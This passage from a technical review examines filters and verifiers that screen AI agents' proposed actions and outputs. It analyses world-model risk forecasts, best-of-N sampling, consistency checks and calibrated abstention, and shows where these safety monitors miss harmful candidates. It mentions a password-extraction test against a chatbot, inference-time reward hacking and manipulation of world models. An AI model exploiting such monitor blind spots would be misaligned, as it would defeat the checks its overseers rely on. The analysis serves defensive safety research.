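| Harmless | 20 | 940 | 960 |

Accuracy is the share of all commands that the predictor classifies correctly, here (10 + 940) / 1,000, or 95%. Recall is the share of harmful commands that it flags, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are harmful, here 10 out of 30, or 33%. A predictor that passed every command would be 96% accurate but flag none of the harmful ones.

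A more cautious predictor might flag 32 of the harmful commands and 80 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy falls to 91.2%, but its recall rises to 80%. It lets through eight harmful commands instead of 30, but wrongly rejects 60 more harmless ones. For the database, this is clearly the better filter. Similarly, in tests by Zhao and colleagues, some of the less accurate models had steadier recall than more accurate ones.

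The evaluation also measured whether the predictor named the right rule. For every step that either the predictor or the reference labels marked as risky, the test was whether their lists of broken rules shared at least one rule. A correct warning with the wrong reason may still block the action, but it can lead the agent to fix something harmless and try again. In the household tests, both recall and agreement on rules were often weak when the predictor received only general safety guidance, or rules extracted from other tasks, instead of the rules for the current task.

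### Risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well the models predict delayed harm. In the recorded runs, the shortest forecast covered the proposed action, and longer ones each covered a single later action, up to the sixth on digital tasks and the third on household tasks. For several models, recall and agreement on rules dropped sharply after the first action, while accuracy stayed about the same. The decline was not always steady. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept comparatively stable recall when it judged a later step directly.

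Building the forecast one step at a time did not reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, it gave higher accuracy at the sixth action than a direct judgement, but lower recall. SafePred avoids long simulated chains because of a similar concern.

But the scoring is stricter than a filter needs. A predictor that correctly predicts a data leak but places it one step early is scored as a false alarm on that step and a miss on the next. It also has to predict the agent's later choices. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) uses a less strict target for conversations with a language model. Its forecaster estimates how many turns remain before a conversation first becomes unsafe, and it anticipated 88.3% of violations. That figure is recall measured on chat rather than actions, and it doesn't show how many harmless conversations the forecaster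 would interrupt.

Long-range errors also matter more in some tasks than in others. If an agent drafts a report containing private data and publishes it three steps later, the gate can still block publication, and by then it needs only a short forecast. A later check can't help if an early step makes the harm unavoidable, as with the overfull shopping cart that the agent could no longer bring within budget.

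### Familiar and unfamiliar environments

World models can be very accurate in a narrow setting. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on recorded interactions to predict the exact text of an environment's response. A seven-billion-parameter model was right 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a text-based household with fixed rules. It was right 79% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and only 49% of the time for external software tools, whose responses are varied. Large general models without this training did much worse. Given three examples, the best of them reached 77% in ALFWorld.

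Errors in single steps can add up over a whole task. A GPT-4o agent succeeded in 29.4% of WebShop tasks when it acted directly in the shop. When it acted in the world model instead and Li and colleagues replayed its actions in the shop, only 16.5% succeeded. Giving the world model real search results at the start removed almost all of the gap. A similar precaution for the disk agent might be to look up which backups exist instead of relying on a prediction.

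The world models were also less reliable for behaviour that was rare in their training data. In a simulated science laboratory, the weaker GPT-4o-mini chose actions inside a world model trained only on GPT-4o's runs. These actions succeeded in the real environment about half as often as actions it chose in the real environment itself (a ratio of 0.49). Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. Safety filters may have the same problem, because recordings of competent agents probably contain few disastrous commands. A world model could then predict routine maintenance almost perfectly but predict harmful deletions poorly.

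Even an imperfect world model can help an agent with irreversible decisions. In another WebShop test, the agent simulated each purchase and went ahead only if the world model predicted success. All seven agents succeeded more often with this check, but more checking was not always better. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks per task, but only to 25.6% with up to fifty. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and lead it to act in ways the world model predicts less well.

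These errors are accidental, but *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can also manipulate world models and so mislead the agents that rely on them.

### What happens when the predictions are garbled

If a gate makes an agent safer because its predictions are informative, corrupting the predictions should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the digital tasks. In four versions of the test, they deleted the explanation that comes with a prediction, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with neutral filler, or damaged its key words. In a fifth, they switched predictions of "safe" to "risky" and vice versa.

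With Qwen3.5-27B, the normal gate scored 85.10 for adherence and 82.41 for completion. When unrelated text replaced the explanation, adherence rose to 88.56 and completion fell to 71.92. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safety gain does not necessarily mean the agent used the prediction properly.

That conclusion is reasonable for the explanations, but it doesn't extend to prediction as a whole. All four versions that spoiled the text kept the verdict of risky or safe, so the gate could still use it to block dangerous actions. Blocking a deletion prevents the loss even if the agent receives a spoiled explanation. The explanation seems to matter more for finding an acceptable alternative, which would account for the ten-point loss in task completion.

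The adherence score also favours agents that do less. Liu and colleagues found that violations increase with the number of actions an agent takes. When the predictions were reversed, Qwen's adherence score rose to 90.13 while its completion score fell to 13.67, and Gemini scored 100 for adherence but 4.70 for completion. Presumably the gate was blocking most of the ordinary actions that the predictor had judged safe. Some of the gain with unrelated text may also come from agents getting less done.

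It is also possible that any interruption helps, because it makes the agent reconsider. A gate that blocked actions at random, as often as the real one, would test this, but none of the experiment's eight conditions included one. When explanations were missing, unrelated or damaged, GLM's adherence rose, but Gemini's adherence and task completion both fell, so the content of the explanation apparently did matter for Gemini.

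Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents actual results instead of forecasts by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's adherence rose from 72.20 with ordinary forecasts to 82.38, and its completion score rose slightly. Adherence did not improve for Qwen or GLM. All three still committed violations, but not necessarily because they ignored the results. The copy shows the result of only one step, so an action that is harmless in itself can pass and still lead to a later violation.

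The clearest evidence that a forecast's content can matter comes from a model trained to use it. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard that writes a summary of what is likely to happen, then judges whether the agent is on a safe path. On LPS-Bench, a set of long computer tasks, attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time when the guard had no summary, 7.5% when it used its own, and 5.3% when it was given a summary of what actually happened next. The guard's remaining failures therefore come mostly from its judgement rather than its forecasts.

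Forecasts also reduced unnecessary blocking. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, agents completed 68% of harmless tasks with the full guard and 56% when the guard judged without a summary. The training method also mattered. Xiong and colleagues rewarded the model for summaries that matched what actually happened and for summaries that led to correct safety judgements. When they rewarded only the match, the attack success rate on LPS-Bench rose to 19.5%, close to the 21.1% for a guard trained without forecasting.

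## Bounds that assume candidates fail independently

The simplest guarantee for a filter ignores prediction errors. It assumes that the outcome predictor finds a harmless candidate whenever the set contains one, so harm occurs only when every candidate is harmful. If each of N candidates is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are harmful is p^N. For p = 0.2, this is 0.8% with three candidates, 0.032% with five, and about one in ten million with ten.

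### The premises of the bound

Four premises go into this result:

1. The agent runs only the candidate that the filter selects.
2. The predictor never prefers a harmful candidate to a harmless one.
3. Every request carries the same probability p that a candidate is harmful.
4. For a given request, one harmful candidate makes the others neither more nor less likely to be harmful.

No real predictor satisfies premise 2. A program can easily satisfy premise 4 by calling the model five times with the same prompt. Each call uses fresh random numbers, so the samples are independent draws. If the model instead writes all five commands in a single reply, they are not independent, because each depends on the ones before it.

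More often, the bound fails because p differs between requests. Suppose the disk agent never proposes a harmful command for half of its requests, but does so with probability 0.4 for the other half. The average is still 0.2, but all five candidates are harmful for 0.4^5, or about 1%, of the requests in the second half. That is 0.5% of all requests, sixteen times the bound. In the extreme case, every sample is harmful for the one request in five that the generator misreads, and none is harmful for the rest, so five candidates are no safer than one.

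For a filter that may abstain and whose predictor recognises every harmful candidate, p^N is the probability of abstention rather than of harm.

### Choosing the shortest predicted recovery

The closest real application is in computer security. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) use a language model to advise a security team after a cyberattack. Recovery has six stages: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring services. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 examples, most of them generated by larger language models.

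At each step, the model reads the system's logs and proposes three candidate actions. The same model then predicts which stages an action would complete, proposes a follow-up action, and predicts again, continuing until all six stages are complete. It does this three times for each candidate, and the system picks the candidate with the shortest average predicted recovery time. The system cannot abstain.

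Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged, so their analysis concerns wasted actions more than harmful ones. One part of the analysis covers the predictor and the other covers the generator.

The first result states when the predictor picks a useful action. It assumes that the set contains at least one, that true and predicted recovery times are finite, and that the system runs enough simulations for their average to match the model's expectation. It also requires that

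δ > 2 · η · J · (Ĵ + 1).

Here δ is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any useful action brings. J is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and Ĵ is the longest that the model predicts. The prediction error η is an upper bound, for every state and action, on the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next state. That sum lies between 0 and 2.

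The proof uses the bound on prediction error to limit how wrong a simulated recovery can be. If every single-step prediction is within η, the model's estimate of the time left in any state is off by at most η · J · Ĵ. Scoring a candidate takes one more prediction, which adds at most η · J. A useless action can look better than a useful one only if the errors for the two actions add up to at least δ, the gap between them. The condition makes δ too large for this to happen. The proof does not assume that the candidates are independent.

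The condition is very strict. Suppose half of the model's actions are useless and each useful one completes one stage. Recovery then takes 12 steps on average, and each useful action reduces the expected number of remaining steps by two. If the model also predicts 12 steps, η must be below 2 / (2 × 12 × 13), or 0.0064. The model may then assign no more than 0.32% of the probability to the wrong next states, for any action in any state. Among the predictors in the previous section, only the small model that Li and colleagues trained on a text-based household reached this level, with 99.9% accuracy on average. That average doesn't show that the model met the limit for every action in every state.

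The definitions also have a gap. An action that lengthens recovery, such as wiping a good backup, does not count as hallucinated because it changes the recovery time. Such an action would make δ negative, but the proof assumes δ is positive. A simple fix is to define δ using only actions that shorten recovery. The same argument then rules out damaging actions too.

### Estimating the chance that all candidates are useless

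The second result concerns h, the probability that a single proposed action is hallucinated. The developers estimate h by drawing L actions and measuring the fraction that are hallucinated. By Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent draws, the probability that h exceeds the measured rate by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²L). They then give the probability that all N candidates are hallucinated as h^N.

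The bound relies on two independence assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality requires the L test actions to be independent, and the term h^N requires the N candidates to fail independently. Hammar and colleagues state the first assumption in their proof but use h^N without justifying it. They drew their test actions from logs of several incidents, so the measured rate is an average, and the model may nearly always fail on some incidents even when that average is much lower.

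The sampling margin alone weakens the bound considerably. The evaluation used 30 test actions and a confidence of 99%, which makes the margin ε about 0.28. If 6 of the 30 actions were hallucinated, the bound would have to use a hallucination rate of 0.48 instead of 0.2. For five candidates, the bound would then be 2.5% instead of 0.032%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 920 test actions.

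In tests on 25 recorded incidents, the system needed an average of 13.46 actions to recover, counting each action that included unnecessary steps as two. Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models, needed 16.21. Without the simulated recoveries, the system's average rose to 20.87 and its share of failed recoveries rose from 3% to 7.75%, so the selection step helped.

The measured hallucination rate stayed below the theoretical bound, but the margin was so wide that this only weakly supports the bound. The rate fell roughly linearly as N increased, whereas h^N falls exponentially. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the condition on the predictor was not fully met, citing the small number of simulations. Candidates that fail on the same incidents would also make the rate fall more slowly, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Hammar and colleagues recommend that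 a person check most actions before execution.

### Abstaining when predicted outcomes disagree

A later system by the same researchers can abstain. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, treat disagreement between candidates as a warning sign. They also widen the definition of a hallucinated action to include any that lengthens the remaining work. The algorithm repeats four steps:

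1. The model proposes N candidate actions.
2. The same model predicts the time T that would remain after each one.
3. The system computes a consistency score, λ = exp(−β · V), where V is the variance of the N predicted times (their average squared distance from the mean) and β sets how fast the score drops.
4. If λ is above a threshold γ, the system recommends the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains, obtains an outside evaluation of the action it would have chosen, adds this to the prompt and returns to step 1.

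The evaluation can come from a security expert or from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network where the system can try the action. The experiments used N = 3 and β = γ = 0.9.

These settings require near-perfect agreement among the predicted times. For predictions of 10, 11 and 12 steps, the variance is 2/3 and λ is 0.55. Hammar and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate three effective actions with similar estimates, but the system would abstain at a threshold of 0.9. It would also abstain for predictions of 9, 10 and 10, which give a λ of 0.82. If one candidate is useful and two are not, a good predictor should give them different times, so the system abstains when choosing among candidates helps most. When a set passes, the predicted times are so close that the choice of candidate hardly matters.

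To set the threshold, the developers collect n candidate sets from which the system would select a hallucinated action if it never abstained. They compute λ for each set and sort the scores in ascending order. For a target κ, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up. If that position exceeds n, the system always abstains. With n = 100 and κ = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th score. The theorem assumes that these calibration sets are independent draws from one distribution and that the new set comes from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the probability that the system fails to abstain on the new set is at most κ.

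The proof uses the fact that all n + 1 scores are independent draws from one distribution. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any position among them, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most κ. This independence is between cases; candidates within a set may depend on each other in any way, provided that the calibration sets contain the same dependence. The theorem also makes no assumption about how accurate the predicted times are.

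The theorem covers only new sets that lead to a hallucinated selection, as the calibration sets do. It limits how often such a selection passes, which differs from the share of recommended actions that are hallucinated. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 candidate sets lead to a hallucinated selection and 5% of these pass, while 30% of the 60 good ones pass. The system then accepts 2 bad actions and 18 good ones, so 10% of accepted actions are hallucinated. Because the system keeps generating sets until one passes, this 10% is the figure that matters to the operator, unless feedback improves later rounds. Feedback also changes what the model proposes, so later sets no longer come from the distribution that the theorem assumes.

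A second theorem bounds the expected regret of this learning from feedback, where regret is the total shortfall of the chosen actions compared with the best available one. After K rounds, the expected regret is at most C · √(|A| · K · ln K), where C is a constant and |A| is the number of possible actions. The theorem assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the Bayesian probability that it is the best, and that the feedback is a number equal on average to the time the action saves. The experiments used written explanations as feedback instead. For free-form text, |A| is very large, although the developers set it to 10 when they compared the bound with their measurements.

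On the same 25 incidents, the average recovery time fell to 12.02 actions. Removing the option to abstain raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 6%, which is good evidence that the consistency check caught some bad actions. The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of these requests were unnecessary, so about half of its abstentions were false rejections. The larger models apparently received no such feedback, so the comparison with them reflects the feedback as well as the filter.

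### When every candidate targets the same non-existent fault

Hammar and colleagues' example of a hallucinated action is repairing a vulnerability that does not exist. Suppose an alert reports an attempt to exploit a flaw in a software library that the server does not have, and the attacker actually got in with a stolen password. The model treats the alert as proof of the flaw and proposes three actions: upgrade the library, switch off the vulnerable feature, or block the traffic that the exploit would use.

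The same misreading affects the predictions. For each action, the model predicts that the server will be secure against a repeat attack and that five steps will remain. The variance is zero, so λ = exp(0) = 1, the highest possible score. The system therefore breaks the tie at random instead of abstaining or asking for feedback. It recommends a repair that does nothing, so the stolen password still works.

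If one of the three candidates had been to check which software is installed, with seven steps predicted to remain, λ would have been 0.45. The system would have abstained, and an evaluation in the digital twin could have exposed the error. The consistency check therefore catches confusion that varies from sample to sample but misses a mistake that all the samples share.

The 2025 bound also fails here, because its condition on the predictor requires at least one useful candidate and there is none. If the model misreads such alerts in one incident out of five, and all its samples share the mistake, all three candidates will be useless 20% of the time, whereas h^3 gives 0.8%.

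The calibrated threshold is more reliable when candidates fail together, but it can make the system abstain every time. This happens if at least five of the 100 calibration sets show complete agreement on a useless action, because the 96th score is then 1 and no set can score above 1. The developers' threshold of 0.9 implies that at most four of their 100 calibration sets scored higher. Whether this is also true of next year's incidents depends on how often the model misreads them the same way across samples.

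An agent may also notice the mistake by comparing its predictions with what happens afterwards. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) does this and revises its theory of the attack when the two differ. In the example, new logins with the stolen password would contradict the prediction that the server was secure, but the agent would see them only after making the useless repair.

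### Several votes on each output

Watts and Sokol presented Repeated Checking with Regeneration at a workshop in August 2026, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. The method draws many samples from the verifier instead of comparing many candidates. The generator writes one reply, and n checkers vote on whether it is acceptable. The checkers are all samples of one language model with the same instructions. If at least k approve, the system releases the reply. Otherwise, the generator writes new replies until one passes. The checkers judge the reply itself and do not predict its consequences.

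Let b be the share of replies that are bad, and let a single checker approve a bad reply with probability a_b and a good one with probability a_g. If the votes are independent, the number of approvals follows the binomial distribution, and a bad reply passes with probability

P_b = Σ C(n, i) · a_b^i · (1 − a_b)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. The same formula with a_g gives P_g for good replies. The share of released replies that are bad is then b · P_b / (b · P_b + (1 − b) · P_g).

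This binomial step assumes independence. Suppose the system requires a fixed fraction β of the votes, with β between a_b and a_g. As n grows, P_g approaches 1, while P_b is at most exp(−n · D), where D = β · ln(β/a_b) + (1 − β) · ln((1 − β)/(1 − a_b)). The failure rate thus falls exponentially with the number of checkers, while the computation required rises only about linearly.

In one of two tests, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it. It revealed the password in 11 of 50 replies, so b is 0.22. Checkers approved bad replies 18.4% of the time and good replies 95.3% of the time. One check cost 1.41 times as much as one reply. When approval requires half of the votes, the formulas give these results.

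| Checkers | Approvals required | Chance that a bad reply passes | Bad share of released replies | Cost relative to one unchecked reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 22% | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.3% | 0.36% | 23 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.044% | 0.013% | 45 |

The other test gave GPT-4o-mini a mathematics problem. The model almost always solved it at first, but gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 cases after a scripted user insisted on a different solution. The checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, saw only the problem and the final answer, so they were not under the same pressure. This probably helped them catch the generator's errors.

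Watts and Sokol ran each test with six checkers until 1,000 replies had passed. In the mathematics test, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong, close to the formula's prediction of 15.5%. In the password test, 3.2% of the released replies gave the password away, compared with a prediction of 2.2%. Watts and Sokol report that both tests required four approvals, but their predictions match the formula only for three. For four, the formula gives 3.7% and 0.35%. The mismatch is probably because the 2024 version of their paper counted disapprovals. If a reply is rejected only when at least four of the six checkers disapprove, it can pass with three approvals.

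The formula probably predicted too little harm in the password test because some bad replies are harder to recognise than others. Checkers who see the same reply vote independently, since each vote is a fresh sample. But a reply that hides the password cleverly may get far more approvals than average, and such replies make up a growing share of those that pass. A second estimate, which gives each sampled reply its own approval rate, predicted 4.2%. Under this estimate, reducing the failure rate tenfold takes 13.4 times as much compute as one unchecked reply, about four times what the simpler formula gives.

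In the 2026 version, the researchers also prove that the failure rate keeps falling exponentially with cost if the reply with the highest approval rate is safe. As n grows, a suitable threshold lets that reply through and blocks all others. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify this condition because there are too many possible replies.

This makes the estimated failure rate of one in a trillion, at 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply, hard to rely on. The estimate extrapolates from 11 bad replies, all to the same prompt. Suppose one reply in a thousand gives the password away in a form that checkers approve as readily as a normal answer. A sample of 50 would probably contain no such reply. Adding checkers would remove the other leaks, but about 0.13% of released replies would still reveal the password no matter how many checkers were added.

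## When the predictor accepts a harmful candidate

Every real predictor accepts some harmful candidates, and the bound p^N does not cover such predictors. Drawing more samples makes the filter abstain less often, but it does not make the actions the filter releases safer. If the filter picks the highest-scoring candidate, more samples can make those actions more dangerous.

### Taking the first candidate that passes

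Consider a filter that checks candidates one at a time, releases the first one that the predictor accepts, and abstains after N rejections. Three probabilities describe it:

- p is the chance that a candidate is harmful.
- f is the chance that the predictor accepts a harmful candidate.
- t is the chance that the predictor accepts a harmless candidate.

A candidate passes with probability a = pf + (1 − p)t. The filter reaches candidate number k only if it has rejected the k − 1 candidates before it, which happens with probability (1 − a)^(k − 1). The chance that candidate k is both harmful and accepted is pf. Adding up the N positions gives

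probability of harm = (pf / a) · (1 − (1 − a)^N)

probability of abstention = (1 − a)^N.

This assumes that the three probabilities are the same for every request and that candidates pass or fail independently. For p = 0.2, f = 0.1 and t = 0.9, a is 0.74 and the results are as follows.

| Candidates | Harm | Abstention | Harmless action released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 26.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 2.52% | 6.8% | 90.7% |
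| 3 | 2.66% | 1.8% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 2.70% | 0.1% | 97.2% |
| No limit | 2.70% | 0% | 97.3% |

Harm rises slightly with the number of candidates, N, because the filter releases an action for more requests. The harmful share of released actions is pf/a, or 2.7%, for any N.

Extra samples do reduce harm if the filter must run a candidate even when it rejects them all, like the robot filter of Pappa and colleagues. With these figures, 69% of rejected candidates are harmful, so such a filter causes harm in 20% of requests with one sample, 7.2% with two and 2.8% with five. As samples are added, the rate falls toward the same 2.7%.

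The limit pf/a depends only on the odds that a candidate is harmless, here 4 to 1, and the ratio t/f, here 9. Multiplying them gives 36 harmless releases for each harmful one. To reduce harmful releases to one in a thousand, the operator would need a t/f of about 250, or a generator that proposes harmful commands less than 1% of the time.

Extra samples can still help indirectly, by making a stricter threshold practical. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers f to 0.01 and t to 0.5. With one candidate, the filter abstains on 60% of requests, which few operators would tolerate. With five candidates, it abstains on 7.6% and causes harm in 0.46%. The original threshold with two candidates has about the same abstention rate but more than five times the rate of harm.

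Iyengar derives the same formula for the chance of releasing a correct answer. He tested the effect of the threshold on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults for an agent to repair, with a language model as verifier. With a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good repairs and the agent had no other attempt. His planning method therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The method counts abstention as a failure and gives no extra weight to a harmful release, so a safety filter would need a stricter threshold even for a single attempt.

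### Why late acceptances are less trustworthy

The formula treats every request as equally difficult. In practice, a long run of rejections suggests that the request is hard, in which case the next acceptance is more likely to be a mistake.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. A model wrote programs for short tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, until one passed the small set of tests that came with the task. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted program was correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

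To find the best number of attempts, they drew 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model. A correct release earned one point, a wrong release lost between zero and eight points, and abstaining earned nothing. They shuffled the programs 1,000 times and averaged the score for each limit on the number of attempts. The best limit was often below ten, even though the scoring did not penalize extra attempts. When a wrong release lost four points, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task.

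The same paper explains why with a simple model, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. A program is correct 87% of the time on the 58% of tasks that count as easy, and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following chances that the process ends at each attempt.

| Attempt | Releases a correct program | Releases a wrong program | Wrong share of releases |
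|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

Most easy tasks end at the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does more than about five times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

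Stroebl and colleagues also found that a weaker model with unlimited attempts often could not match the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of its accepted programs were wrong. They attribute much of this to a subset of tasks with poor tests, which means false acceptances clustered on those tasks. Their verifiers never rejected a correct program, which is unusual. The decline was steeper in some settings than in others, and for the Code Llama and Command models the best number of attempts was much higher when errors carried a small penalty.

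A later experiment in mathematics found the same pattern with human judges. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem. A verifier checked only each solution's final answer against a reference answer. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then read 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from.

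| When the first accepted solution appeared | Accepted solutions that people judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Attempts 1–2 | 28% |
| Attempts 3–4 | 35% |
| Attempts 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the gap between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise to 49% is clear. Solutions that reach the correct final answer by faulty reasoning also count as wrong. The earliest group leaves out problems on which both of the first two solutions passed. These problems are probably easier, so the true error rate for early acceptances may be below 28%.

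Rao and colleagues explain the rise with a short calculation. Suppose the verifier accepts one in ten wrong answers, and one in eight of all answers passes. Wrong answers alone would account for a pass rate of nearly one in ten, so only about 3% of all answers can be correct, and 78% of those that pass are wrong. If one in ten of all answers passes, all of those that pass are estimated to be wrong.

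They were choosing training examples, not blocking actions, but one of their tests resembles a safety filter with a known flaw. They replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". With two samples per problem, Llama-3.1-8B matched a false reference in 4.3% of cases. With sixteen samples, it did so in 28.1%. The model had no information about which references were false, so the increase came from sampling more often.

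### Stronger generators and a fixed predictor

The value of f depends on both the generator and the predictor. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false acceptances, which is compatible with Iyengar's result because their study measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, rather than the share of wrong programs that are accepted.

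Both trends can hold at once. Suppose 80% of the weaker model's programs and 10% of the stronger model's are wrong, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's acceptance rates, 5.7% of the weaker model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3.3% of the stronger model's, even though the tests miss a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes.

An operator who upgrades the generator and keeps the old value of f may therefore underestimate the risk. Adjusting the threshold may help if the predictor gives a score, but tests that only pass or fail an answer have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare wrong mathematical answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only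 nine did, about as many as chance would produce.

### Why the highest score can be the wrong one

A filter that picks the highest-scoring candidate can also fail because a candidate may score well either by being safe or by being overrated by the predictor. Drawing more samples gives both kinds more chances to appear. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

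An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 20% of all candidates are harmful, and the predictor ranks them like this:

- In the lower half of scores, 35% of candidates are harmful.
- Between the middle and the top 1%, 4% are harmful.
- In the top 1%, 50% are harmful, because these are mostly commands that the predictor misreads as perfectly safe.

One filter picks the highest score. The other releases the first candidate from the upper half and abstains if there is none.

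| Candidates | Harm, highest score | Harm, first above threshold | Abstention, first above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 3.7% | 25% |
| 6 | 7.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 33.2% | 4.9% | 0% |

With up to six candidates, picking the one with the highest score mostly avoids the bad lower half. With more, the set is increasingly likely to contain a candidate from the top 1%, and the rate of harm climbs towards 50%. The threshold filter's rate never exceeds 4.9%, because the filter gives an overrated command no preference over others that pass. Testing the predictor on typical outputs would hardly reveal the difference, since only one output in 200 is both harmful and in the top 1%.

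The highest scores can also be the most reliable. Iyengar proves that, as N grows, the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates approaches the accuracy of candidates with the very highest scores. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, choosing the highest combined score from several verifiers gave 86% to 93% correct answers, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reached only about 43%, less than a single call to a judge. An operator therefore has to check candidates with extreme scores separately, but an ordinary test set contains few of them.

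*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why a predictor with a low average error can still accept a harmful candidate. It defines ε² as the predictor's expected squared error on the generator's outputs. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the predictor can still give a perfect score to a worthless output that has a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, because 1/400 equals 0.05². A set of 400 samples contains that output 63% of the time, and it then gets the top score.

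They also prove a limit on what any selection method can achieve. Let C measure how rare the best outputs are for the generator. If there is one best output and the generator produces it once in 100 samples, C is 100. For C of at least 16, there are always cases in which the expected quality of the selected output falls short of the best by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it requires a more accurate predictor or a generator that produces good outputs more often, rather than more computation.

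### Limiting the influence of the score

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling at what Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold, the number of candidates beyond which the predicted score keeps rising but true quality falls. In the example above, the threshold is six. According to their theorem, as the number of candidates N grows, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. If it reverses only once, the best N is easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to improve steadily.

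As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose the average true quality of outputs at score percentile x is x − 1.95x² + 1.106x³, which rises, falls and rises again. If the highest-scoring output is picked, expected quality is 0.127 with one sample, 0.134 with two, 0.132 with five and 0.141 with twenty, so it changes direction twice. A developer who sees quality start to fall may therefore have found only a local peak. The theorem does hold for picking the highest score if average quality has at most one turning point as the score rises.

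Another option is to keep the sample size and weaken the preference for high scores. In soft best-of-N, the system picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and at very large λ it always takes the candidate with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and picks the one with the highest score. Its average score is very close to the highest possible for a given departure from the generator's normal behaviour.

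The HedgeTune algorithm sets N, λ or the average sample size to the value that gives the best true quality. It requires outputs for which both the predicted and the true quality are known. This requirement is hard to meet for a safety filter, because a set of 1,000 labelled commands contains only about ten from the top 1% of scores. The set therefore gives a poor estimate of true quality at the highest scores, where the trouble occurs.

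Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises selection that makes some outputs far more frequent than they are under the generator, because the predictor's errors on rare outputs could be large. A parameter sets the strength of the penalty. The system applies the penalty by rejection sampling, accepting each sample with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable parameter, the method gets as close to the best quality as their lower limit allows, up to a constant factor, and that quality does not decline as N grows.

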